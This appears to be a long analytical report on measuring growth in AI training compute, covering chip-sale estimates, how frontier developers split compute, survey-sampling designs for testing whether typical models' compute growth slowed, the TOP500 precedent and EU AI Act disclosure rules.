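Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

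Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on this method. He said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate of total computing power is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures.

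The evidence for other manufacturers is weaker. Google's chips are mostly for its own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to make. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) bases its estimate for Amazon on two data-centre campuses with about 1.3 million of the company's Trainium2 chips, judged to be roughly half of the total. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

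The totals leave out gaming GPUs, although some people train models on them. They also include retired chips, but these have little effect on the totals while sales grow this fast, because by the figures above over 90% of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than two years old.

A larger problem is that new chips take time to install. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took only weeks. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

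A constant lag lowers the level of operational compute without much affecting its growth rate, but a changing lag distorts that rate. If the stock of sold chips triples in a year while the lag lengthens from one quarter to two, operational compute grows only 2.3x that year. Lags lengthened in early 2025, when overheating server racks delayed many GB200 installations for months.

Assuming the same lag for every chip causes another error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately. If the stock triples each year, 56% of all chips sold are running at any time. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give an estimate of 33%.

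### Who uses the chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10–15%, and its computing power had been growing about 4x a year. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed with figures for each developer, covering research, training and inference (running finished models). Its methodology adds rougher estimates for a year earlier:

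| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.3–2.2 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.8–1.7 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.6–0.7 million | 3.0x |
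| Total | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | 4.2x |

The total is 38% of operational compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two, so it is likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported of the large ones, because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The DeepMind estimate depends much more on judgement. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, but some of that runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's compute between about a third and two thirds, and says this involves significant guesswork.

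Nobody has a full breakdown of what the remaining chips do. Epoch AI suggests that they serve smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for images, audio, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, probably use a large share of them. In mid-2025 some analysts estimated that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and Meta trains some of these systems on thousands of chips. Such models could be among the largest missing from the public databases.

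If operational compute tripled along with sales, compute outside the five frontier developers grew about 2.6x in 2025. Chen and colleagues found slower growth, 1.7x a year, for the hardware behind the median language-processing paper. The two figures are compatible because most chips outside the five developers probably belong to companies, and many of those chips run finished models instead of training new ones.

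### From the total to the average run

Total compute and average compute are linked by an identity:

total capacity × share spent on training = number of runs × mean compute per run

Total capacity here is the number of operations that the world's chips can perform in a year at realistic utilisation. The share and the number of runs must cover the same kinds of run, so if the share includes failed experiments, the number of runs must too.

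The same relation holds for growth:

growth of mean run = growth of capacity × growth of training share / growth in number of runs

Suppose capacity triples, the training share stays the same and the number of runs doubles. The mean run is then 3/2 = 1.5 times as large. If the training share also falls by a third, say from 30% to 20%, the multiple is 3 × (2/3) / 2 = 1, so the mean run could stay the same size even while chip sales grew rapidly.

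Assuming a one-quarter lag, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% utilisation, these chips together could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, or 400 times the training compute of Grok 4.

Now suppose that 5% of this, or 10²⁸ FLOP, goes to completed training runs. Twenty runs the size of Grok 4 would use practically all of it. Add 100,000 small runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and together they use only 10²⁴ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the total. The mean run is then about 10²³ FLOP and the median 10¹⁹. Three changes show how little the two have to do with each other:

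- If the twenty large runs double in size, the mean doubles and the median stays the same.
- If all the small runs double in size, the median doubles and the mean rises by 0.01%.
- If the number of small runs doubles, the mean halves, although nobody's run has become smaller.

OpenAI's spending on training runs was almost as concentrated in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. That is roughly four fifths of the estimated cost of the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025.

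### How laboratories divide their compute

Applying the identity requires the share of compute spending that goes to training, and OpenAI's is the best documented. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), including about $500 million for final training runs, and $1.8 billion on inference. The training share was therefore 7% if it covers only final runs, and up to 74% if it covers all R&D. The rest of the R&D compute went to uses such as experiments, unreleased models and generating synthetic training data.

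Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute is very uncertain. Shares of spending also understate the final runs' share of computing operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

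Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The R&D share therefore fell by about a third, from 74% in 2024 to about 50%, much as in the worked example above. OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.5x that year, so its R&D compute grew only about 3x. The exact drop in share is uncertain because the 2024 figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

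The largest training run can also shrink while total compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its fleet of chips was growing several-fold. It is also unclear whether inference will keep taking a larger share of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that leading companies will shift compute away from serving customers and towards research experiments, synthetic data and post-training.

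No comparable figures exist for recommender systems or most other uses outside the frontier laboratories, so nobody can calculate the worldwide training share.

### How long the frontier can outgrow the total

The compute used in the largest training run equals the world's total computing capacity, multiplied by the developer's share of that capacity and by the share of the developer's compute that goes to the run. The largest run can grow faster than total capacity only if at least one of those shares rises, and neither can exceed 100%.

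Until 2025, training compute for frontier runs grew faster than total compute, mainly because the runs lasted longer rather than because they used a larger share of the world's chips at any one time. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the hardware used for frontier runs had grown about 2.4x a year, compared with 2.3x for the stock of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, so developers will eventually need a larger share of the chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

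Developers as a whole are already taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which doubles in about 2.5 years. Epoch AI did not calculate what happens to everyone else, but it follows from the same assumptions:

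| Year | OpenAI and Anthropic's share | Growth of everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6x |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4x |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1x |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3x |

In this scenario, compute growth would slow smoothly for other users first, while the two leading companies would keep growing their compute 4x a year until they ran out of chips to take over. This is the opposite of the pattern Lohn suggested. In an early sign of such competition for chips, Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

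The share could rise faster than in the illustration. If total compute grows 2.6x a year, as it did recently, and the five developers' compute grows 4x a year, their share doubles in 1.6 years. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, and their computing power should grow faster because chips keep getting faster for their price. But long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity to other customers. Some growth also comes at the expense of other frontier developers. For instance, Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which added nothing to the five developers' total.

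A single training run uses a much smaller share of the available compute than a developer's whole fleet does. Training Grok 4 took only about 0.25% of the computation that the chips running at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. A developer could therefore train a far larger model without new chips if it took existing ones away from experiments and customers.

### Which trends chip data can test

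Chip data show that the world's total AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. If it grows 2.5x a year, total training compute can't grow 4x a year indefinitely, whatever the mix of models. To find the trend in total training compute, researchers would also need to know what share of the world's AI computing power is used for training. To find the arithmetic mean per run, they would also need the number of runs.

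These data cannot show how training compute is changing for the typical model, the subject of Lohn's question. In the example above, the 100,000 small runs use 0.0005% of the world's yearly capacity. If their compute grew 4x a year while capacity grew 2.5x, they would take about 26 years to fill it. Compute for ordinary models could therefore stagnate or grow as fast as the frontier's for a decade without visibly affecting chip sales.

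## How to test it

A test of Lohn's suggestion needs a sample of individual models, including small ones, because chip sales can't show how much compute the typical model takes. Most of the methods that survey statisticians and ecologists have long used to study populations nobody can list in full also apply to models. Getting the data is harder, because many developers never recorded the information a test would need.

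### Fixing the question in advance

The test that best matches Lohn's question counts each project that trains a model from scratch once, at its largest size, and tracks the geometric mean of training compute, with the median as a check. A researcher should publish these choices before collecting any data, along with the dates to compare and the rules for estimating compute. Earlier analyses of the same few models reached opposite conclusions because they started or split the series at different points.

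The sample's dates matter most. Epoch AI puts the slowdown in frontier compute growth at about January 2018, so a sample that starts in 2020 can't show whether growth slowed for other models at the same time. Comparing 2014–2017 with 2018–2021 would test whether compute growth for all models slowed when the frontier's did, and comparing 2018–2021 with 2022–2025 would test for a more recent slowdown.

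The researcher should also write down which results would count for or against Lohn. If the growth rate for all models fell around 2018 by as much as it did at the frontier, he was wrong. If the rate stayed the same across all three windows, he was right on the natural reading of "more smoothly". If it fell modestly from each window to the next, that would fit the other reading, in which growth slows smoothly.

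### Combining lists

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. No single frame covers all models, but four together cover a good deal:

- papers on arXiv, the site where most machine-learning researchers post their work, drawn at random within each year;
- uploads to Hugging Face and similar repositories, also drawn at random by year;
- job logs from computing clusters, which include runs that nobody published;
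- a list of the largest models that is as complete as possible.

Papers are the best starting point because arXiv records the date of each one and keeps obscure work. But most papers don't train a model from scratch. Only 13.3% of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues studied were about pretraining. At that rate, a researcher would have to screen about 13,000 papers to find 1,700 suitable projects. This is feasible, since Chen and colleagues analysed nearly 14,000. A language model could do the first screening while people check a random sample of its results.

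Hugging Face includes models without papers, but its model platform is too new to cover 2014–2017. Adding its models only from the second window onwards would change the mix of models at about the same time as the suspected bend. The comparison around 2018 should therefore use only papers, and the comparison of the two later windows can include uploads. Fewer machine-learning researchers posted on arXiv in 2014 than do now, so a second sample from conference proceedings should be used to check whether that affects the results.

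Cluster logs are better for finding out what the other lists miss than as a sampling frame, because the clusters whose owners share logs are not a random selection. A university could link the jobs on its cluster to projects and count how many of those projects led to a paper or an upload. If the unpublished projects used a tenth of the compute of the published ones and made up the same share of all projects every year, leaving them out would raise the trend line without changing its slope. If the compute ratio or the share changed over time, the researcher would have to correct for it.

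Epoch AI's database is the obvious source for the largest models. Epoch AI flags 521 entries as trained, or possibly trained, with at least 10²³ FLOP. A researcher can include all of those that fit the definition instead of taking a sample.

### Sampling by scale and weighting the results

A simple random sample would contain almost no large models. The remedy is to divide each year's projects into strata, or groups, by scale, sample the groups at different rates, and then weight each project by the inverse of its chance of selection. Here is a made-up year with 100,000 projects:

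| Stratum | Projects | Sampled | Chance of selection | Weight | Average log₁₀ of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90,000 | 300 | 1 in 300 | 300 | 18 |
| Medium | 9,900 | 300 | 1 in 33 | 33 | 21 |
| Large | 100 | 100 | certain | 1 | 24 |

Each sampled small project stands for 300 projects and each large one only for itself. The weighted average is

(90,000 × 18 + 9,900 × 21 + 100 × 24) / 100,000 = 18.30

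so the geometric mean is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The plain average of the 700 sampled projects is 20.14, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 70 times too high. A simple random sample of 700 would have avoided this error, but on average it would have contained fewer than one of the 100 large projects.

Weights matter even more when measuring growth. If the researcher samples 100 small and 500 medium projects the next year, the plain average rises to 21.0 although no project has changed, which would look like 7x growth in one year. The weighted average stays at 18.30.

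Nobody knows a project's compute before investigating it, so the strata must be based on something quick to check, such as the number of chips reported in the paper or the size of the uploaded file. Some projects will end up in the wrong stratum, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because each project's weight depends on its chance of selection, not its true compute.

The chance of selection takes some care when a project appears on several lists. With a chance p₁ of selection through one list and p₂ through another, drawn separately, the overall chance is

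1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Pythia, for example, is a model family with one paper and 16 uploaded models. If the researcher draws 1% of papers and 0.1% of uploads, the project has a 1% chance of being drawn through its paper and about a 1.6% chance through its uploads. The overall chance is about 2.6%, which gives the project a weight of 39. Leaving out the uploads would give it a weight of 100.

### Filling in missing compute

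Many of the sampled papers will not include a compute figure. If they give the chip, the number of chips and the running time, the hardware-based estimate needs only utilisation. Utilisation is the least documented quantity of all, and Epoch AI has a figure for it in only 63 of its 3,731 entries.

Assuming 40% utilisation for every project would overestimate compute for the many small projects that run their chips less efficiently. It could also distort the trend. If utilisation in ordinary projects rose from 10% to 30% over eight years, true growth of 3x a year would appear as 2.6x. A better approach is to calculate utilisation for some well-documented projects, such as Llama 2, in each year and stratum, and use the average for similar projects.

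When a paper reports too little to estimate its training compute, the researcher has to ask its authors. Following up repeatedly with a random sample of them gives better information than emailing everyone once, because those who answer a single email may be unusual. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 sampled projects report enough. The researcher picks 150 of the other 600 at random, keeps asking, and gets usable answers from 90. Those 90 represent 60% of the non-reporting projects, or 36% of the whole sample. The remaining 24% stay unknown.

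With averages of 19.5 for the log compute of projects that reported and 18.5 for those that answered later, the overall average is

0.40 × 19.5 + 0.36 × 18.5 + 0.24 × x = 14.46 + 0.24x

where x is the average for the projects that remain unknown. If x could be anywhere from 17.5 to 20.5, the overall average is between 18.66 and 19.38. The level is uncertain by a factor of about five. Over eight years, the worst case would shift the growth rate by 0.09 OOM a year, enough to turn 3x into anything from 2.4x to 3.7x.

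These bounds are far too loose to detect a slowdown. If the unknown projects moved steadily from the bottom of the range to the top in one four-year window and back down in the next, they alone would create an apparent slowdown of 0.36 OOM a year. By comparison, a fall in growth from 4x to 3x a year is a slowdown of only 0.125 OOM a year. To rule out such a false alarm without further assumptions, the unknown share would have to be below about 8%.

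The researcher could instead assume that x shifts by at most 0.5 OOM within a window relative to the other projects. That limits the false slowdown to 0.06 OOM a year, even with 24% unknown. The assumption is reasonable but nobody can check it, so the researcher should also publish how the result changes under looser assumptions. The limit also suggests that, after the first few thousand projects, money is probably better spent on tracking down silent authors than on adding new projects.

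### Estimating what every list misses

Overlap between lists gives some idea of how many projects appear on neither. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. For two lists of models the estimate is

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of projects on both. Suppose 1,000 projects have papers, 600 have uploads and 300 have both. Uploads then cover 30% of the projects with papers. If they also cover 30% of all projects, the total is 600 / 0.30 = 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,300, so both miss 700. The researcher doesn't need complete lists of papers for this, because a random sample of papers is enough to estimate the 30%.

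The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list makes a project neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here. Research groups that believe in openness tend to publish both a paper and a model, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. But hobbyists often upload models without writing papers, and companies often write papers without releasing models, which makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large.

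Models that never appear anywhere are a worse problem. If there were also 8,000 fraud-detection and recommendation models that their owners neither described nor uploaded, the true total would be 10,000, but the three counts would stay at 1,000, 600 and 300, so the estimate would still be 2,000. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of models that had some chance of getting on a list.

Separate estimates by field, year and scale would help, since projects within a group have more similar chances of being listed. A third list would also help, because the researcher could then estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. If a model has one name in its paper and another on Hugging Face, the researcher may miss the overlap and overestimate the total. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much compute the missing projects used, so the researcher would also need cluster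 logs or a survey of companies.

### How many models the test needs

The required sample size depends mostly on how widely models differ in compute. Suppose the standard deviation around the trend line is 1.5 OOM, as in the earlier examples, and the test must distinguish growth of 4x a year in one four-year window from 3x a year in the next. Such tests conventionally use 5% significance, which means they find a change in 5% of cases when growth has not changed, and 80% power, which means they detect a real change of this size in 80% of cases.

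The calculation for n models in each window, spread evenly over time, goes as follows:

1. The variance of the release dates in a four-year window is 4² / 12 = 1.33.
2. The standard error of the slope in one window is 1.5 / √(1.33n) = 1.30 / √n.
3. The difference between two slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, 1.84 / √n.
4. The difference to detect is log₁₀ 4 − log₁₀ 3 = 0.125 OOM a year.
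5. For the chosen significance and power, this difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

Solving 0.125 = 2.80 × 1.84 / √n gives √n ≈ 41, so n ≈ 1,700 projects per window, or about 5,100 for all three. Only the ratio of the growth rates matters, so we could also use the same sample to distinguish growth of 2x a year from 1.5x, which may be closer to the range for ordinary models.

Other assumptions change the number a great deal:

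| Change in growth per year | Spread (OOM) | Length of each window | Models in each window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x to 3x | 1.5 | 4 years | 1,700 |
| 4x to 3x | 1.8 | 4 years | 2,400 |
| 4x to 3x | 1.5 | 8 years | 420 |
| 4x to 2x | 1.5 | 4 years | 290 |
| 4x to 3.5x | 1.5 | 4 years | 7,900 |

The spread of 1.8 is the square root of 3.27, the average squared error for notable models in Epoch AI's 2024 refit. The spread across all models could well be wider. Projects from the same laboratory also tend to be similar, and unequal weights usually reduce precision somewhat, so 2,500 to 3,000 per window would be a safer target than 1,700.

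No existing database is nearly large enough. Epoch AI's refit used 333 compute estimates for notable models over 14 years. Its very wide interval for growth since February 2022, 1.5x to 11.8x a year, is about what the same formula gives for 100 models over 27 months.

There are too few frontier models for a large enough sample. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the top 10 models in the refit had a spread of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, so telling 4x from 3x would take roughly 400 models per window. Epoch AI lists only 138 models that were ever in the top 5 at release, so even a complete set of frontier models could leave it unclear whether the underlying trend had changed.

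### Choosing between trend shapes

The researcher should then fit all three shapes to the same data: constant, kinked and smoothly slowing. Epoch AI strangely left the smoothly slowing one out of its 2024 comparison, even though it noted in a footnote that such a trend would fit OpenAI's flagship GPT models better than a straight line. Five models are too few to prove much, but this was a reason to try the curve on the larger datasets.

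BIC is a reasonable way to compare the shapes, but it penalizes extra parameters heavily. With 3,400 models in two windows, the penalty is ln(3,400) ≈ 8 points for a smoothly slowing trend and 16 for a kinked one. If growth fell from 4x to 3x halfway through, a kink at the right date would improve the fit by only about 9 points on average, so a straight line would usually have a better BIC than a kink with a fitted date. The main test should therefore be the comparison of slopes between windows fixed in advance, with BIC second.

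Telling a sudden slowdown from a gradual one takes many more models than detecting either. In this example, the best smoothly slowing curve gives 15/16 of the improvement in fit that the kink gives, so distinguishing the two with the same statistical power would take 16 times as many models, about 54,000. The proposed sample could show that growth had slowed, but not whether it slowed suddenly or gradually.

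Later data help distinguish the kinked curve from the smoothly slowing one, because the two separate after the period used to fit them. The researcher can fit all the shapes to data from 2014–2021 and see which best predicts 2022–2025. In the same example, the two curves would be 0.5 orders of magnitude apart by the end of 2025, a factor of about three. The smooth curve's prediction would have a standard error of about 0.33 orders of magnitude, so the comparison would be informative but not decisive.

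The held-out models must come from later years than the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI also checked its fits by 10-fold cross-validation, in which an analyst splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. If each part mixes models from all years, as in a random split, this mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps, not how well it forecasts. Cross-validation still cast doubt on one result. For Google DeepMind's top models, BIC favoured a sudden jump over steady growth by 34 points, but the fit with the jump had a higher average squared prediction error (1.50 versus 1.37), and Epoch AI kept the steady-growth fit.

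### Comparing the median with the top

An average can't show whether typical and large models are drifting apart. Quantile regression can, and it does so without the researcher having to divide the models into "large" and "regular" first. It draws a line that a chosen share q of models fall below. For a model at distance d from the line, measured in OOM, the penalty is

q × d if the model is above the line, and (1 − q) × d if it is below

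and the fitted line is the one with the smallest total penalty, after multiplying each model's penalty by its sampling weight. With q = 0.5 the two penalties are equal, and the line follows the median. With q = 0.9, a model above the line costs nine times as much as one equally far below it. This pushes the line up until only about a tenth of the models remain above it.

Fitting lines for the median, 90th and 99th percentiles (q = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99) gives three growth rates from one sample. If the median grew 2x a year and the 99th percentile 4x, the ratio between them would grow tenfold every 3.3 years. Parallel lines would mean the whole distribution was growing at the same rate. If only the upper line bent, that would match the pattern Lohn suspected.

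The method also works well with poor records, because the position of the line depends mostly on which side of it each model falls, not on how far away the model is. A single H100 running at its theoretical peak for a week performs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If an author remembers only that training took less than a week on one H100, the model is certainly below a line at 10²² FLOP.

Measuring growth at separate percentiles requires a larger sample. If log compute follows a bell curve, telling 4x growth from 3x takes about 2,700 models per window for the median, 5,000 for the 90th percentile and 24,000 for the 99th, because few models lie near the upper percentiles. These figures are for a simple random sample. Sampling large projects at a higher rate reduces the number of models needed for the upper percentiles, so the design should include the list of the largest models even though it hardly affects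 the average.

### Thirty years of supercomputers

The TOP500 list of supercomputers is the best precedent for reporting several statistics side by side. Its editors have ranked the world's 500 fastest known machines twice a year since 1993, always by their speed on the same benchmark, called Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations. They track first place, last place and the sum of all 500. In 2015, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that these had stopped growing together:

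| Statistic | Growth per year, early period | Break that the editors fitted | Growth per year, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last place | 1.91x | 2008 | 1.55x to 2015, then 1.29x to 2026 |
| Sum (or average) | 1.91x | 2013 | 1.41x from 2013 to 2026 |
| First place | about 1.9x | none by 2015 | 1.46x from 2015 to 2026 |

The rates up to 2026 follow from two later sources. The Register's *Top500* (2013) gives a total of 223 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for June 2013. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives a total of 18.73 × 10¹⁸ for June 2026, with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ for first place and 2.66 × 10¹⁵ for last place.

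Anyone who tracked only the total performance of the TOP500 list would have noticed the slowdown five years late. TOP500's June 2014 announcement, *China's Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot*, explains that very large new machines had made up for weaker growth at the bottom of the list until mid-2013. According to The Next Platform, Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, believed it contained two populations, a few giant government-funded machines and many commercial ones that grew more slowly. The first-place machine was 205 times as fast as the last-place one in 2015 and 826 times as fast in 2026.

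In supercomputing, growth slowed first at the bottom, the opposite of what Lohn suggested for AI. This shows that the top and the rest can grow at different rates for years while total growth still looks normal, but we can't infer from it which pattern AI models will follow.

The editors could also explain why growth had slowed, because they recorded the parts of each machine as well as its speed. Performance per processor socket had kept growing at 1.45x a year, but growth in the number of sockets in a new machine had fallen from 1.29x to 1.07x a year. A survey of AI models should likewise record chip type, number of chips and running time separately, even when the author supplies a total compute figure. Then, if growth has slowed, the researcher can check whether developers stopped adding chips, stopped lengthening runs or had to wait for faster hardware.

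Like a list of frontier models, the TOP500 covers only the top of the distribution and depends on what owners submit. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, had never been on the list before. The list also mixes old machines with new ones. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, noted that the average machine's time on the list had tripled since 2008. Only 27 systems were new in the November 2026 edition, the fewest ever according to TOP500 (2026). Growth in such a list therefore partly reflects how long owners keep their machines. A study of AI models avoids this problem by counting each model only in the year of its release.

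### Legal reporting as a partial census

Governments can require developers to disclose figures that researchers can only request. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its *Annex XI* (2024) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the computational resources and time used for training. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

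Within those limits, the records are better than anything researchers have. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice asks for training compute to two significant figures, the measurement method, and the number of days each type of chip ran. From the compute and chip-days, the European Commission's AI Office could calculate utilisation, which nearly every public record lacks. The Commission may also prescribe how providers measure compute, according to its *Article 53* page, which reproduces the Act as of July 2026. A prescribed method would remove one source of drift in the estimates.

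However, the figures are confidential, and hardly anyone can see them. The AI Office gets the precise number, but only if it asks. National authorities get the order of magnitude, and companies that build on the model get nothing. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page shows, but a list without compute figures would show only that each model is probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, since the Commission can also designate smaller models.

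The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright and summaries of training data. Information about older models will arrive late because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

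The American state laws are less useful for this test. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't require them to publish training compute. At most, the laws could help confirm which models used the most compute.

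Most other models escape all of these laws:

- Providers of open-source models don't have to document compute unless the model poses systemic risk.
- Fine-tuning an existing model makes someone a provider only if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.
- Models that developers use only for research and never put on the EU market are outside the Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.
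- Recommendation systems, game-playing programs and most scientific models don't generate language, images or video, so the 10²³ FLOP rule of thumb doesn't cover them.

Some developers may also fail to declare training runs that the law covers. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify undeclared runs.

The Commission could publish each year how many models fall into each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, which would make its records much more useful without revealing trade secrets. Rounding a figure to the nearest power of ten adds an error of about 0.3 OOM. Given a natural spread of 1.5 OOM, this error raises the required sample size by only 4%. The Commission could merge any range that contains just one or two models with the next.

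Such counts would supply the top stratum of the test, at least for language, image and video models on the European market. The samples of papers and uploads would still be needed, because in the three-stratum example a complete legal census above 10²³ FLOP would cover only about 100 of the 100,000 projects, and the typical project would be far below the threshold.

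## What a slowing but rising trend would mean for forecasts

A five-year forecast of training compute depends heavily on whether growth slows, but very little on whether it slows suddenly or gradually. For example, suppose three trends all start at 0.7 OOM a year, or 5x, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models. The constant trend stays at that rate. In the smoothly slowing trend, annual growth falls by 0.05 OOM each year. In the kinked trend, growth drops to 0.4 OOM a year (2.5x) after year three.

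| Trend | Growth after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5 OOM | 7.0 OOM | 10.5 OOM |
| Smoothly slowing | 2.9 OOM | 4.5 OOM | 4.9 OOM |
| Kinked | 2.9 OOM | 4.9 OOM | 6.9 OOM |

After five years, the two slowing trends differ by about 6%, far less than the error in a typical compute estimate. Both are roughly a quarter as high as the constant trend. After ten years, the kinked trend is 2.5 times as high as the smooth one, and the constant trend is more than 100 times as high as either. The smooth trend stops growing in year 14 and stays level in the table from then on, so by year 15 the kinked trend is 100 times as high as the smooth one.

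The differences look smaller when measured in years. Another 10,000-fold increase, like the one at the frontier since 2020, would take 5.7 years on the constant trend, 7.8 on the kinked one and 8.0 on the smooth one.

A five-year forecast therefore doesn't require knowing whether growth slowed abruptly or gradually, which would take data on tens of thousands of models to determine. A fifteen-year forecast does, but past data alone probably can't settle the question, so the reasons growth might slow matter more than how well a curve fits the data.

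### Which trend a forecast needs

| Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| What the best models will be able to do | the largest training runs and the leading developers' research compute |
| How many models will exceed a regulatory threshold | the upper part of the distribution |
| Demand for chips and electricity | aggregate compute |
| How far ordinary models will lag behind the best | the lower part of the distribution |

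Using the wrong trend can cause very large errors. If the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 grew 5x a year, like frontier training compute, it would exceed 60 billion by the end of 2030. At its recent rate of 2.6x a year, it would reach 2.4 billion. An electricity forecast needs a further correction because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when it projected how many models would pass various compute thresholds. It started from investment in the largest run, and in its median scenario all the projected runs together used about five times as much compute as the largest. This would have taken an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the projected cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Training still needed about 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch AI expected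 all AI data centres to use.

Kumar and Manning (2025) combined two growth rates for their forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The summed training compute of notable models had grown 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while an analysis by Dean put growth in compute for all AI workloads at 3.4x a year. After four years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of 12. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, which yields 4.1x a year, and acknowledged that the weighting was subjective.

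Even the right trend can mislead if it has recently bent. Starting from GPT-3, one can project forward at the two rates that Epoch AI found in data up to June 2020, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones:

| | March 2023 (GPT-4) | July 2025 (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at 3.2x a year | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Projection at 6.9x a year | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
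| Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

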